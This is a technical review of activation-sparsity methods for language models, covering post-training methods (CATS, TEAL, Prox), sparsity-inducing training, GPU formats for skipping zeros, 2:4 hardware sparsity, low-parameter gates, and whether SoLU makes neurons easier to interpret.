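Diffusion language models write a whole passage at once and refine it over many steps. Szatkowski and colleagues tested one, LLaDA-8B, which has the same architecture as Llama 3 8B. The critical sparsity of its intermediate vector averaged 68%, ranging from 51% on a pronoun-resolution task to 83% on questions about everyday physics. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 52%, but on a different set of tasks. On three tasks used to test both models, LLaDA's critical sparsity was only slightly higher.

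A diffusion model could save more if the same entries stayed important from one step to the next. Outside the earliest layers, the overlap between consecutive steps was too small for this, so a system would have to choose the entries again at each step.

### CATS and TEAL

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *CATS*, base the choice of neurons on the gate. They run 500 text samples through the model and find, for each layer, the threshold t below which a chosen share of gate values falls. The layer then uses

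gate value = σ(gᵢ · x) if |σ(gᵢ · x)| ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

and skips uᵢ and vᵢ for every neuron whose gate is zero.

| Gate sparsity | Average accuracy, Mistral 7B | Average accuracy, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 68.9% | 64.3% |
| 70% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| 90% | 43.7% | 47.6% |
| ReLU in place of SiLU, no retraining | 32.3% | 35.3% |

Replacing SiLU with ReLU harms the model so much because ReLU discards sizeable negative values and keeps tiny positive ones. At 50% gate sparsity, CATS made Mistral 7B about 21% faster and Llama 2 7B about 18% faster. The speedups are small because the models still compute every gate and all the attention layers.

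TEAL, the method of James Liu and colleagues, thins the input of every weight matrix, including those in attention. The product of a matrix W and a vector x is a sum over columns,

Wx = Σⱼ xⱼwⱼ

so when |xⱼ| falls below a threshold, the system need not load column wⱼ. A search decides how to divide the sparsity among the seven matrices in each block. It starts with none and repeatedly thins the input of whichever matrix adds the least error to the block's output. For Llama 3 8B this takes less than an hour on one A100. The down-projection, which reads the intermediate vector, usually ends up the sparsest of the three MLP matrices and the up-projection the least sparse.

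| Average score on six tasks | Full model | 25% | 40% | 50% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.5 | 56.4 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.7 | 72.7 | 72.6 | 72.0 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.1 | 67.7 | 66.2 | 63.4 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.4 | 80.2 | 79.3 | 78.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.0 | 66.6 | 65.5 | 64.2 | 58.9 |

These percentages cover attention as well as the MLP layers. CATS has to zero 89.7% of the gates in Llama 2 7B to reach 40% by the same count, and the model stops working. On an A6000, a workstation GPU, TEAL generated text up to 1.53 times as fast at 40% sparsity and 1.8 times as fast at 50%. On an A100, which loads weights faster, it was at most 1.34 times as fast at 40% and 1.45 times as fast at 50%.

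Like other methods of this kind, TEAL works best when processing one sequence at a time. In one layer of Llama 2 7B, zeroing 60% of the down-projection's inputs for a single sequence caused about as much error as zeroing 38% for a batch of four.

Ma and colleagues choose neurons once per prompt instead of once per token. Their system records which neurons matter while the model processes the prompt, then uses only those to generate the answer, which made generation 18–25% faster. The method assumes that the same neurons matter for the prompt and the answer.

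### Prox: estimate first, then compute exactly

*Prox* (July 2026) returns to the intermediate vector. It first tests an ideal case in which the exact intermediate values are available in advance. Skipping 70% of the neurons in this case raises perplexity by less than 3% in most models. *Prox* then replaces the exact values with a substitute that takes less compute. This is possible because the system needs only the ranking of the neurons, which can stay accurate despite errors that would make the values unusable.

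The system keeps a second copy of the gate and up-projection matrices in 4-bit numbers, a quarter of the usual size. In the first of two stages, it multiplies this copy by the largest entries of x to get rough intermediate values, then selects the neurons whose values exceed a threshold. In the second stage, it computes those neurons with the original weights.

Both stages count towards the cost. If s₁ is the share of input entries dropped in the first stage and s₂ the share of neurons skipped in the second, the saving is

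e = s₂ − (2/9)(1 − s₁)

on the assumption that a 4-bit multiplication takes a third as long as an ordinary one. For e = 70%, the researchers use s₁ = 70% and s₂ = 76.7%. The rough estimate then costs 6.7% of a full layer and the exact computation 23.3%.

In tests on Qwen3-8B, the rough and exact rankings agreed on about 82% of the selected neurons. Passing the rough values on instead of recomputing them in the second stage lowered the score at 70% sparsity from 68.6 to 44.3.

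The comparison covers four methods on ten models. One of the methods, COUNTDOWN, selects neurons based on the up-projection. Sparsity is the share of the MLP layers' computation saved, and the scores are averages over the ten models.

| Sparsity | CATS | COUNTDOWN | TEAL | Prox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| 40% | 59.2 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| 50% | 46.4 | 64.8 | 68.7 | 69.9 |
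| 60% | 30.7 | 50.1 | 66.4 | 68.8 |
| 70% | not possible | not possible | 57.4 | 65.2 |

CATS looks much worse here than in its own paper because it always uses the full gate matrix. It therefore has to zero 60% of the gates to save 40% of the layer's work, and 90% to save 60%.

On average, only Prox at 40% sparsity keeps at least 99% of the original score, the threshold used for critical sparsity. TEAL's score starts to fall steeply between 60% and 70% sparsity, while Prox loses 6.4 points by 70%. The headline speedup of 1.99 times was measured on an A6000 with Mistral 7B at 70% sparsity, where the model's score fell from 71.1 to 67.5. On an A100, speedups at that sparsity ranged from 1.2 to 1.6 times.

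TEAL was about as fast as Prox at equal sparsity, so Prox's advantage is its accuracy. But Prox needs about 12% more storage for weights and does not yet support large batches. Szatkowski and colleagues point out that speculative decoding, in which a faster draft model proposes several tokens for the full model to check, can speed up generation by up to four times without changing the output. They see activation sparsity as an addition to such techniques.

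COUNTDOWN beat CATS in every comparison, which suggests that selecting neurons by the up-projection works better than selecting them by the gate in a finished model. *SGA-Sparse* (Yin and Li, 2026) reports the same for Llama 3.2 3B, where selecting by the up-projection gave 9.8 points higher accuracy at 85% sparsity. After Yin and Li trained the model on 10 billion tokens with the selection in place, the gate led by 1.5 points. The gate's weakness therefore comes from how developers train these models, and further training can remove it.

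### Are larger models sparser?

Critical sparsity tends to rise with model size. For all inputs, it increases with each larger model in all three families. For the intermediate vector, it rises by 24 points in Gemma 3 between 1 and 27 billion parameters, but shows no steady increase in Qwen 2.5 above 3 billion. Other studies measured different things and had mixed results. Li and colleagues found that larger T5 models were sparser, and Voita and colleagues found the same for OPT models, but in *Sparsing Law* size made little difference.

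| Models | Quantity measured | As size grows |
|---|---|---|
| T5, ReLU, depth and width varied separately | Share of exact zeros on each token | Sparser |
| OPT, ReLU, 125 million to 66 billion parameters | Neurons that never fire, and how often the rest do | Sparser, in the first half of the layers |
| Gated ReLU and SiLU models, 0.1 to 1.2 billion | Neurons one can skip for 1% higher perplexity, with unlimited training data | ReLU slightly denser, SiLU slightly sparser |
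| Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, 0.5 to 32 billion | Entries one can zero for 1% lower accuracy | More tolerant |

Differences in model shape account for much of the disagreement between the T5 results and *Sparsing Law*. Deeper, narrower models were sparser in both studies, but *Sparsing Law* kept the ratio of depth to width similar when comparing models of different sizes.

The ratio of width to depth doesn't explain the extra sparsity of the largest OPT model. That model has vectors of length 9,216 and 64 layers, a ratio of 144, which is beyond the range where Luo and colleagues saw any effect. Its extra sparsity comes largely from dead neurons in the early layers, and these may depend on OPT's biases. An average over all layers could hide or exaggerate such a change in the early layers.

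For current models, the choice of performance measure matters at least as much. TEAL's results at 50% sparsity show this, because James Liu and colleagues report both accuracy and perplexity for the same models.

| Model | Points lost on six tasks | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.2 | 7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.6 | 6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.6 | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.7 | 14% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.2 | 47% |

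The 70-billion-parameter models tolerate sparsity better than the smaller ones when measured by accuracy, but worse when measured by perplexity. The two measures differ even more for Gemma 3 12B. Prox at 60% sparsity lowered its average task score only from 77.9 to 77.5, but raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.4 to 946. Limiting the rise in perplexity to 1% would therefore allow far less sparsity in this model than limiting the drop in accuracy to 1%.

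Part of the rise in critical sparsity may therefore come from the tests. The same questions are easier for larger models, and models tend to tolerate more sparsity on easier questions. A multiple-choice answer can also stay correct while the model's probabilities for individual words get much worse.

Szatkowski and colleagues also found that the effective rank of the activations, a measure of how many independent directions they use, shrinks relative to the vector's length as models grow. Larger models also kept their accuracy at a lower p, meaning with a smaller share of the total magnitude. But gate vectors have about the same effective rank as intermediate vectors and tolerate much less sparsity, so rank alone is a poor predictor of how much sparsity a vector tolerates.

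The amount of training data complicates comparisons between families. Llama 3 8B lost twice as many points as Llama 2 7B at 50% sparsity, and James Liu and colleagues note that newer models trained on more tokens are also harder to quantize. This is consistent with Luo and colleagues' finding that SiLU models become denser with more data. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train one family, up to tens of billions of parameters, with fixed proportions and comparable amounts of data. They would also have to apply both the accuracy limit and the perplexity limit to every model.

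## Models trained to be sparser: how far activity can be cut

Sparsity methods applied after training usually start to reduce accuracy once they skip about half of a model's MLP computation, but training a model to be sparse can cut much more. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Edoardo Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI and NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that uses an average of 29 of the 5,632 neurons (0.5%) in each MLP layer per token. It averaged 46.2% over seven tasks, compared with 46.4% for the same model trained without pressure towards sparsity.

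### A ReLU gate and a penalty

The recipe changes two things. The gate uses ReLU instead of SiLU, so a neuron's activation is

hᵢ = max(0, gᵢ · x) (uᵢ · x)

The training loss also includes an L1 penalty:

loss = prediction error + λ × (average of |hᵢ| over all layers, tokens and neurons)

The penalty falls by the same amount whether an activation shrinks from 3.1 to 3 or from 0.1 to 0. An activation therefore survives only if it improves the prediction by more than it adds to the penalty, and weak activations seldom do. Li and colleagues had used an L1 penalty on a vision transformer, and *ProSparse* used one to convert finished models. Cetin and colleagues applied it from the start of pretraining and left the other settings unchanged. (Anyone reusing their values of λ should check how the code takes the average. As printed, the formula would add only 0.00002 to a loss of about 2.3 if λ were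 0.00002 and the average activation were 1.)

They trained the model on 30 billion tokens of web text at eight values of λ. With no penalty, ReLU left 911 neurons active, about 16% of each layer. With λ = 0.00002, the value they recommend, the number fell to 29. At the highest value, 0.0001, the average was below one neuron per layer, so on many tokens, many MLP layers added nothing. Even then, a few tokens activated several hundred neurons.

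The recommended penalty raised the loss from 2.255 to 2.297, a 4.3% increase in perplexity, although it had little effect on the accuracy scores. *Sparsing Law* allows a perplexity increase of only 1%. The same model with SiLU reached a loss of 2.240 and an accuracy of 47.1%. The accuracy tasks are also fairly insensitive for models this small. On two of the seven, the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored within a few points of guessing, so those scores had little room to fall.

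Task scores start to fall when fewer than about 0.5% of neurons are active, a level close to that of the recommended setting. Cetin and colleagues report essentially no drop in accuracy up to λ = 0.00003, but their detailed results show 44.8% accuracy at that value, 1.6 points below the unpenalised model. The accuracy of a version without a gate fell by a similar amount, from 46.6% to 44.7%.

### Where the remaining activity goes

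Cetin and colleagues ran about a million tokens through the sparse model to see how the number of active neurons varied between tokens. The tokens that activated the fewest neurons were mostly fragments of web addresses, such as "doi", "nlm" and "gov", and the first parts of contractions, such as "doesn" and "couldn". The text that follows these tokens is easy to predict. The tokens that activated the most neurons included "Vermont", "Greeks", "formaldehyde" and "enduring", which carry much more information about the subject of a passage.

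The first few tokens of a sequence also activated far more neurons than later ones, and the number fell steeply after them. The researchers conclude that the model does more computation where a token carries more information or has less context before it. That is plausible, but they list only the six tokens at each extreme and do not measure how the number of active neurons varies with the uncertainty of the next token. The first token may also be a special case. Shvetsov and colleagues found unusually large activations in the early layers of language models, and they cite work arguing that the first token has a distinct role in attention.

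Activity also varied with depth. The first two layers were the least active, and average activity peaked around the sixth of the 28 layers. Without the penalty, it peaked around the thirteenth. This differs from T5, where Li and colleagues found that the first and last layers tended to be denser than those in the middle. In every layer, the token that activated the most neurons often activated more than ten times as many as the average token.

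### Dead neurons under the penalty

The penalty also silences many neurons altogether. Cetin and colleagues count a neuron as dead if it never fires during a training step of about a million tokens. More than 30% of neurons are dead at the recommended λ, and the share rises with stronger penalties. It levels off within roughly the first thousand of the 30,000 steps. As in OPT, some of these neurons may still fire, but too rarely to be detected in a single step.

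Neurons in these MLP layers can evidently stop firing even though the layers have no biases. This makes the lack of biases a less promising explanation for why T5 has no dead neurons. If the vectors entering a layer share a large common component, a gate vector that points away from that component can have a negative dot product with all of them.

The researchers tried two remedies. One delays the penalty: the model trains without it for 5,000 steps, and λ then rises steadily over the next 5,000. The other acts after every step on each gate vector whose neuron never fired, and mixes in a little random noise:

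new gᵢ = 0.9 × old gᵢ + 0.1 × random vector

The random vector has the same spread as the initial weights. If the neuron stays inactive for 22 steps, only about a tenth of the old vector is left. Unlike ReDo, this method doesn't change the neuron's outgoing weights.

| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | λ | Active neurons | Loss | Accuracy | Inference speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
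| No penalty | 0 | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% | none |
| Penalty from the start | 0.00002 | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% | 17.9% |
| Penalty from the start, silent gates mixed with noise | 0.00002 | 29 | 2.298 | 46.6% | 19.1% |
| Delayed penalty | 0.0003 | 108 | 2.293 | 45.9% | 1.9% |

Both remedies removed nearly all the dead neurons. The delayed penalty left the model much less sparse, even at fifteen times the recommended λ, and higher values made training unstable. Mixing in noise preserved the sparsity but did not improve the loss, and the 0.4-point gain in accuracy could easily be chance. Bringing almost a third of the neurons back into use therefore did little for this model. Dewulf and colleagues found a similar result with dormant neurons in models trained with Muon.

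### Getting a GPU to skip scattered zeros

GPUs multiply matrices fastest on tensor cores, circuits that process whole blocks of numbers at once and take as long when most of the numbers are zero. To skip the zeros, a program has to record where the nonzero numbers are and fetch the matching weights. This extra work can take longer than the multiplications it avoids.

ELLPACK, a standard format for sparse matrices, packs the nonzero values of each row together and stores their positions beside them. In an MLP layer, each row holds one token's activations. But a GPU computes a large matrix in rectangular tiles, with separate groups of threads working on different tiles. No group computes a whole row, so packing one requires either slow coordination between groups or another pass over the data in memory.

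The format that Cetin and colleagues designed, tile-wise ELLPACK or TwELL, packs each tile separately. Suppose a token has eight gate values and each tile covers four of them:

0, 3, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0, 2

ELLPACK would make one list from the whole row (3 at position 2, 5 at position 5, 2 at position 8). TwELL makes one list for the left tile (3 at position 2) and another for the right tile (5 at position 5, 2 at position 8), and stores each list's length. The threads that compute a tile can pack it before they write anything to memory. A second GPU program then goes through each token's lists. For every active neuron, it loads uᵢ and vᵢ, computes uᵢ · x and adds the neuron's contribution to the output.

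Training needs another storage format because the model has to keep its activations until it computes the gradients, and a few tokens have far more active neurons than the rest. Tokens with up to 128 active neurons go into a compact table, while the others keep a full-length row in a separate matrix. The gradient computation can then reuse the stored positions of the active neurons and skip the inactive ones.

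These programs speed up batches of thousands of tokens, where Deja Vu no longer saves time loading weights. In such batches arithmetic takes longer than loading, and each token can skip the arithmetic for its own inactive neurons even if those neurons are active for other tokens. But the sparsity has to be extreme. In the unpenalised model, with 16% of neurons active, the programs were slower than dense multiplication.

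### Gains by model size

Cetin and colleagues trained models of four sizes, each with and without the recommended penalty, and timed them on H100 GPUs.

| Parameters | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Change in inference speed | Change in energy per token | Change in training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% | +17.0% | −11.8% | −1.5% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% | +18.1% | −14.6% | +7.1% |
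| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% | +18.8% | −15.0% | +11.6% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% | +20.5% | −17.0% | +21.9% |

The speedup from skipping more than 99% of a model's neurons is limited because the GPU still has to compute every gate value to find out which neurons are active, and the attention layers and the final output layer remain dense. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the up- and down-projections hold about 43% of the weights. If running time were proportional to the weights used, skipping both projections entirely would make the model 1.75 times as fast.

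The measured speedup is only 1.2 times, probably because these dense multiplications already ran efficiently and took up less of the time than their share of the weights suggests. Consistent with this, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was only about 30% faster even under the strongest penalty, which left fewer than one active neuron per layer. The version without a gate gained 11.2%, compared with 17.9% for the gated one, partly because half of its MLP weights have to stay dense instead of a third.

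The gains grow with model size, and the average number of active neurons falls from 39 in the smallest model to 24 in the largest. The four models differ only in depth, from 8 to 38 layers, so some of the growth may come from the output layer, which has a fixed size and takes up a smaller share of a deeper model. The 21.9% gain in training speed also depends on memory, because the sparse model stored less for each token, which let the researchers process more tokens at a time. The training speedup was larger on an RTX PRO 6000, a GPU on which dense multiplications take about twice as long.

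### Spark Transformer and Gemma 3n

A penalty lets the number of active neurons vary from token to token. Spark Transformer, which You and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, instead sets a target of 8% for every token. It keeps the neurons whose scores exceed an estimated cutoff:

θ = m + s · Q(1 − k/d)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the token's d scores, k is the number of neurons to keep, and Q(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. To keep 8% of neurons, Q is 1.41, so a neuron stays active if its score is more than 1.41 standard deviations above the mean. The layer then subtracts the cutoff θ from the scores above it, so that a neuron's output rises gradually from zero instead of jumping when its score crosses θ. The scores may not follow a normal distribution after training, but the share of active neurons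 stayed close to 8% for all 480,000 steps.

The scores used to select neurons are computed from 1,024 of the 2,304 entries in the layer's input vector, and the remaining entries are used only for the selected neurons. According to You et al.'s formula, this cuts the arithmetic in an MLP layer from 127 million operations per token to 36 million, a factor of 3.5. ReLU gates require the whole input, so this design avoids part of the computation that limits the L1-trained models.

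On a four-core CPU, Spark Transformer processed prompts 1.86 times as fast as ordinary Gemma-2, in chunks of 64 tokens. If the 8% of neurons active for each token were independent of those active for the others, a chunk would use 99.5% of the neurons. So this speedup, too, probably comes not from loading fewer weights but from skipping arithmetic and from letting each token attend to at most 256 earlier tokens.

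Google seems to have used the same cutoff in Gemma 3n, a model for phones and laptops. According to pccx's *Gemma 3N*, a hardware project's documentation page, the first ten of the model's 35 layers subtract a cutoff of m + 1.645s from the gate values and set any negative results to zero. This is the Spark formula for k/d = 5%, but the page does not mention Spark Transformer, so the matching formulas are the only evidence of a connection. The other 25 layers have no cutoff, so the model keeps about 73% of its gate values on average. Q-Sparse, a 2024 method that Cetin and colleagues describe briefly, also keeps only the largest activations. When computing gradients, it treats the selection step as if it had kept everything, so discarded activations still receive a training signal.

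### Zeros in patterns that the hardware supports

A model can be trained so that its zeros fall where existing hardware can skip them, which avoids the need to write new GPU programs for scattered zeros. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs since the A100 support 2:4 sparsity, in which at most two of every four consecutive numbers are nonzero. This doubles the speed of a matrix multiplication in theory and raises it by 40–50% in practice. Because the hardware skips only half the numbers, it makes poor use of squared ReLU, which leaves more than 90% of activations at zero.

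*To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026) uses a format named Venom, which divides a matrix into blocks, keeps only four columns in each and applies the 2:4 pattern to those. At high sparsity, the multiplication runs six to seven times as fast. But tokens in the same block must then share active neurons, and forcing a fixed pattern on them severely damaged the model.

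To solve this, the researchers group the neurons by their incoming weights, typically into 16 experts. A router sends each token to the experts whose average weights best match it, and the program reorders the batch so that tokens with the same experts are next to each other. Zhang and colleagues did something similar in *MoEfication* with T5 models that were already trained, but here the grouping is meant to speed up pretraining.

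Where a multiplication involves no sparse activations, Madhyastha and colleagues make the weights sparse. In each group of four weights, they subtract the second-smallest magnitude from every weight's magnitude, stopping at zero and keeping the signs. The group (4, −1, 3, 0.5) becomes (3, 0, 2, 0). This shrinks the surviving weights but avoids the sudden jumps that would otherwise occur when training changes which two weights are smallest.

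Training with only sparse steps raised the loss. With Venom alone, a 1-billion-parameter model ended at a loss of 2.789 instead of 2.758, and with 2:4 sparsity in both weight matrices it ended at 2.844. The final recipe therefore begins with sparse steps and finishes with ordinary ones.

| Model | Sparse steps | Dense steps | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, mixed training | Reported speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
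| 1 billion parameters | 30,000 | 30,000 | 2.758 | 2.755 | 1.35× |
| 7 billion parameters | 10,000 | 38,000 | 1.863 | 1.866 | 1.39× |

The quality results are good, but the researchers calculated the speedups from timings of single multiplications, not whole training runs. The speedup they give for the larger model is also inconsistent with the step counts. Even if the 10,000 sparse steps took no time, training would be only 48,000 / 38,000, or 1.26, times as fast. With their estimated 2.2-fold speedup per sparse step, it would be about 1.13 times as fast.

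### A gate with fewer weights

The cost of a dense gate limits every method that uses the gate to find the active neurons. If s is the sparsity, a gated MLP layer does all the work for one of its three matrices and a share 1 − s for the other two, so the speedup is at most

3 / (3 − 2s)

which is 2.5 at 90% sparsity and can never exceed 3. Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026), in *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, therefore made the gate itself cheaper. They replace its matrix with G + UV, where U and V are thin trainable matrices and G is a fixed matrix with a single 1 in each row. Without G the gate could respond to only a limited number of directions in its input, and the model performed worse.

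In a layer with 7,168 neurons and input vectors of length 2,560, an ordinary gate takes 18.4 million multiplications per token. If U and V are 400 wide, the new gate takes 4.9 million, even though the researchers use the saved weights to raise the number of neurons to 9,787. At 90% sparsity, the whole layer needs 5.5 times less computation than a dense one.

Lomeli and colleagues make models sparse with a method they call model casting. They pause pretraining partway through and replace SiLU with a function that equals SiLU for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. This disturbs the model less than switching to ReLU, which also changes the output for positive inputs. They then continue training with an L1 penalty that grows by 3% after each step where sparsity is below the target and shrinks by 3% when it is above.

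| Model with 0.81 billion parameters | Sparsity | Loss | Calculated speedup of MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU throughout | none | 2.145 | 1.0× |
| Switched to ReLU, no penalty | 76% | 2.159 | 2.0× |
| Cast, ordinary gate | 89% | 2.160 | 2.5× |
| Cast, low-parameter gate from the start | 89% | 2.165 | 5.8× |
| Cast, low-parameter gate added midway | 90% | 2.193 | 7.9× |

The model in the last row has 21% fewer parameters than the one in the first row, which explains much of its higher loss. The researchers emphasise that loss rises by less than 1% in the other two cast models, though perplexity rises by 1.5% and 2.0%. They also contrast their 90% sparsity with the critical sparsity of below 40% that Szatkowski and colleagues found in an 8-billion-parameter model. That figure is based on a 1% drop in accuracy, not a 1% rise in loss, and comes from a model without extra training, so the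 contrast mainly shows the effect of the extra training.

Measured speedups were lower than the calculated ones. In a model with 5.8 billion parameters at 90% sparsity, generating one token at a time, the low-parameter gate made the MLP layers 3.31 times as fast on a GPU, versus 2.06 times with an ordinary gate. On a CPU, the whole model ran 1.88 times as fast with the low-parameter gate and 1.53 times with the ordinary one. Lomeli and colleagues note that processing inputs in batches reduces the benefit, as it does for Deja Vu.

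Casting also worked inside a mixture-of-experts model that uses two of its eight experts on each token. Making the neurons in those experts 88.6% sparse raised the loss from 1.981 to 2.064, while using one expert per token instead of two raised it to 2.073. By the formula above, sparsity cuts the experts' computation by a factor of about 2.4 and dropping an expert cuts it by a factor of 2, so sparsity saved more computation here with a smaller increase in loss.

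### The drop above 70% sparsity

Shvetsov and colleagues found a sharp drop above about 70% sparsity, but their curve covers four kinds of network that behaved very differently. The drop therefore may not conflict with a language model that works at 99.5%. The table shows what happened when they trained each kind of network with GELU and kept only the largest activations.

| Network and measure | Keeping 90% | Keeping 25% | Keeping 10% |
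|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MLP, accuracy | 51.6% | 41.1% | 10.0% |
| MLP with skip connection, accuracy | 47.4% | 41.9% | 32.7% |
| ResNet-18, accuracy | 94.6% | 93.3% | 90.4% |
| MaxViT-Tiny, accuracy | 70.3% | 69.4% | 67.6% |
| GPT-nano, loss | 3.279 | 3.277 | 3.286 |

Only the plain MLP falls to chance accuracy, which is 10% on this ten-class image task. The perplexity of GPT-nano, the one language model, is only 0.7% higher at 91% sparsity than at 11%. Its loss at 91% sparsity is slightly lower than that of an ordinary ReLU version, which is naturally about 89% sparse. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence about language models. The fitted curve explains just over half of the variation in the results.

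The number of active neurons doesn't explain the difference either. The plain MLP has 1,024 neurons per layer, so at 95% sparsity about 51 are active, more than the 29 in the L1-trained model. But those 51 neurons have to carry all the information about the picture, and anything they don't carry is lost to later layers. In a transformer, the residual stream carries the token's vector past every MLP layer, and the attention layers keep working. The MLP with a skip connection fits this explanation, since it kept 27.1% accuracy at 95% sparsity while the plain MLP was at chance. Shvetsov and colleagues point out that the skip connection alone doesn't explain how robust transformers are, and they leave the rest unexplained.

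The studies also made their networks sparse in different ways. Shvetsov and colleagues imposed the same level of sparsity throughout a network, either by keeping a fixed share of activations or by shifting the pre-activations so that a chosen percentage fell below zero. An L1 penalty lets the number of active neurons vary between layers and tokens. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averages 29 active neurons per layer because most tokens need very few, while some use hundreds. A fixed limit of 29 would remove most of the neurons those tokens use, and they may be the tokens for which the MLP layers matter most. Spark Transformer performs well with a nearly fixed share, but its 8% limit leaves about 1,100 neurons for every token. None of these studies trained the same language model to 99.5% sparsity both ways, so it remains unclear how much of the extra sparsity depends on letting the number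 of active neurons vary. The GPT-nano runs stop at 91%, so they don't show at what sparsity a small language model would break down.

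## Softmax linear units: whether sparser neurons are easier to interpret

When only 29 neurons in a layer are active per token, as in Cetin and colleagues' model, a researcher has few neurons to examine, but this helps only if someone can work out what each one responds to. Interpretability researchers hoped that sparse firing would make that easier too, because a neuron that fires rarely seems likely to represent one specific thing, as the token detectors in OPT do.

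Three invented neurons show why this may fail.

| Neuron | Firing frequency | Tokens on which it fires |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | Half in legal text, half in baking recipes |
| B | 50% | The first half of every passage, whatever the text |
| C | 1% | All in legal text |

In a million tokens, neuron A fires on 10,000, and the label "legal text" is wrong for half of them. Neuron B fires on 500,000, and one rule about position explains every case. A is therefore harder to describe than B, even though it is fifty times sparser. A and C fire equally often, so comparing their frequencies doesn't show which of them has two meanings.

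Neuron A is polysemantic, while B and C are monosemantic, meaning each responds to one thing. Real neurons can be more polysemantic than A. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

### Rare features and shared neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as being legal text. Suppose a layer has four neurons and represents each feature by a different pair of them. There are six pairs, so the layer can represent six features, and each neuron is used for three of them.

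This works as long as only one feature is present at a time. If neurons 1 and 2 represent one feature and neurons 3 and 4 another, all four fire when both features are present. The same four would fire for the features stored in neurons 1 and 3 and in neurons 2 and 4, so later layers couldn't distinguish the two cases. Sharing neurons rarely causes this problem when features are rare. If each feature is present on half of all tokens, independently of the others, two or more coincide on 89% of tokens, compared with only 0.15% if each is present on 1%.

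If each feature occurs on 1% of tokens, each neuron in this layer fires on about 3% of tokens and still responds to three features. Neuron sparsity is therefore different from feature sparsity. A neuron that fires on 1% of tokens might respond to one feature that occurs that often, or to 10,000 features that each occur once in a million tokens. Elhage and colleagues point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that language models contain information about people who are probably mentioned even less often.

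Researchers tested the idea on small ReLU networks with artificial data, where they knew the true features. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic. Many of these had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others, so their strongest activations seemed to come from a single feature, while their weaker ones came from a mix. An L1 penalty on the activations removed superposition from these networks but raised the loss.

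### How SoLU makes neurons compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tested whether a change of activation function could make the neurons of real language models easier to interpret. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, replaced GELU with a function they call SoLU. If z is the list of a layer's pre-activations, neuron i outputs

SoLU(z)ᵢ = zᵢ · e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

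or z · softmax(z) for short. In GELU, each neuron's factor depends only on its own pre-activation. The softmax factors add up to 1 over the whole layer, so when one neuron's factor rises, the others must fall.

| Pre-activations | SoLU output | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 3.8 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 1 |

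In the first row, the large values almost eliminate the small ones. The other two rows start with vectors of equal length. The one concentrated on a single neuron loses 5% of its length, and the one spread over four neurons loses 75%. Training should therefore favour representing each feature with its own neuron.

With SoLU alone, the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, which is what one would expect if the models had been relying on superposition. When Elhage and colleagues added a LayerNorm after SoLU, the models matched ordinary ones within 5% of their size, at every size from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters).

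### The blinded ratings

The researchers drew 60 neurons at random from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model at each of five model sizes. The raters, who were some of the paper's authors, did not know which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron reading about 20 text snippets on which it fired strongly. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest firings.

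| Models | Ordinary | SoLU with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

With 60 neurons per model, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The gains at the four smaller sizes are too large and consistent to be chance, but the gain at 64 layers could be. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes.

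They also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. This model scored about halfway between the other two, so competition between neurons may account for only part of the gain.

Some neurons in the SoLU models were much easier to study, especially in the early layers. The researchers found three separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, none of which fired on the English word. They had made almost no progress with early layers in ordinary models.

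### Hidden features

The LayerNorm that restored performance also weakens the case for SoLU. It centres and rescales the activations, which can undo SoLU's suppression of a feature spread over many neurons. For example, in a layer of eight neurons with pre-activations (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0), SoLU shrinks the four 2s to 0.44. LayerNorm then turns the result into (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1), the same output it would have produced without SoLU.

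SoLU's formula divides every neuron's value by the same sum, and LayerNorm cancels any common factor. Elhage and colleagues note that a model with z · e^z in place of SoLU would compute the same output. The exponential still amplifies large pre-activations relative to small ones, but the division changes only the activations before the LayerNorm. The raters saw those activations, whereas the rest of the model uses the LayerNorm's output.

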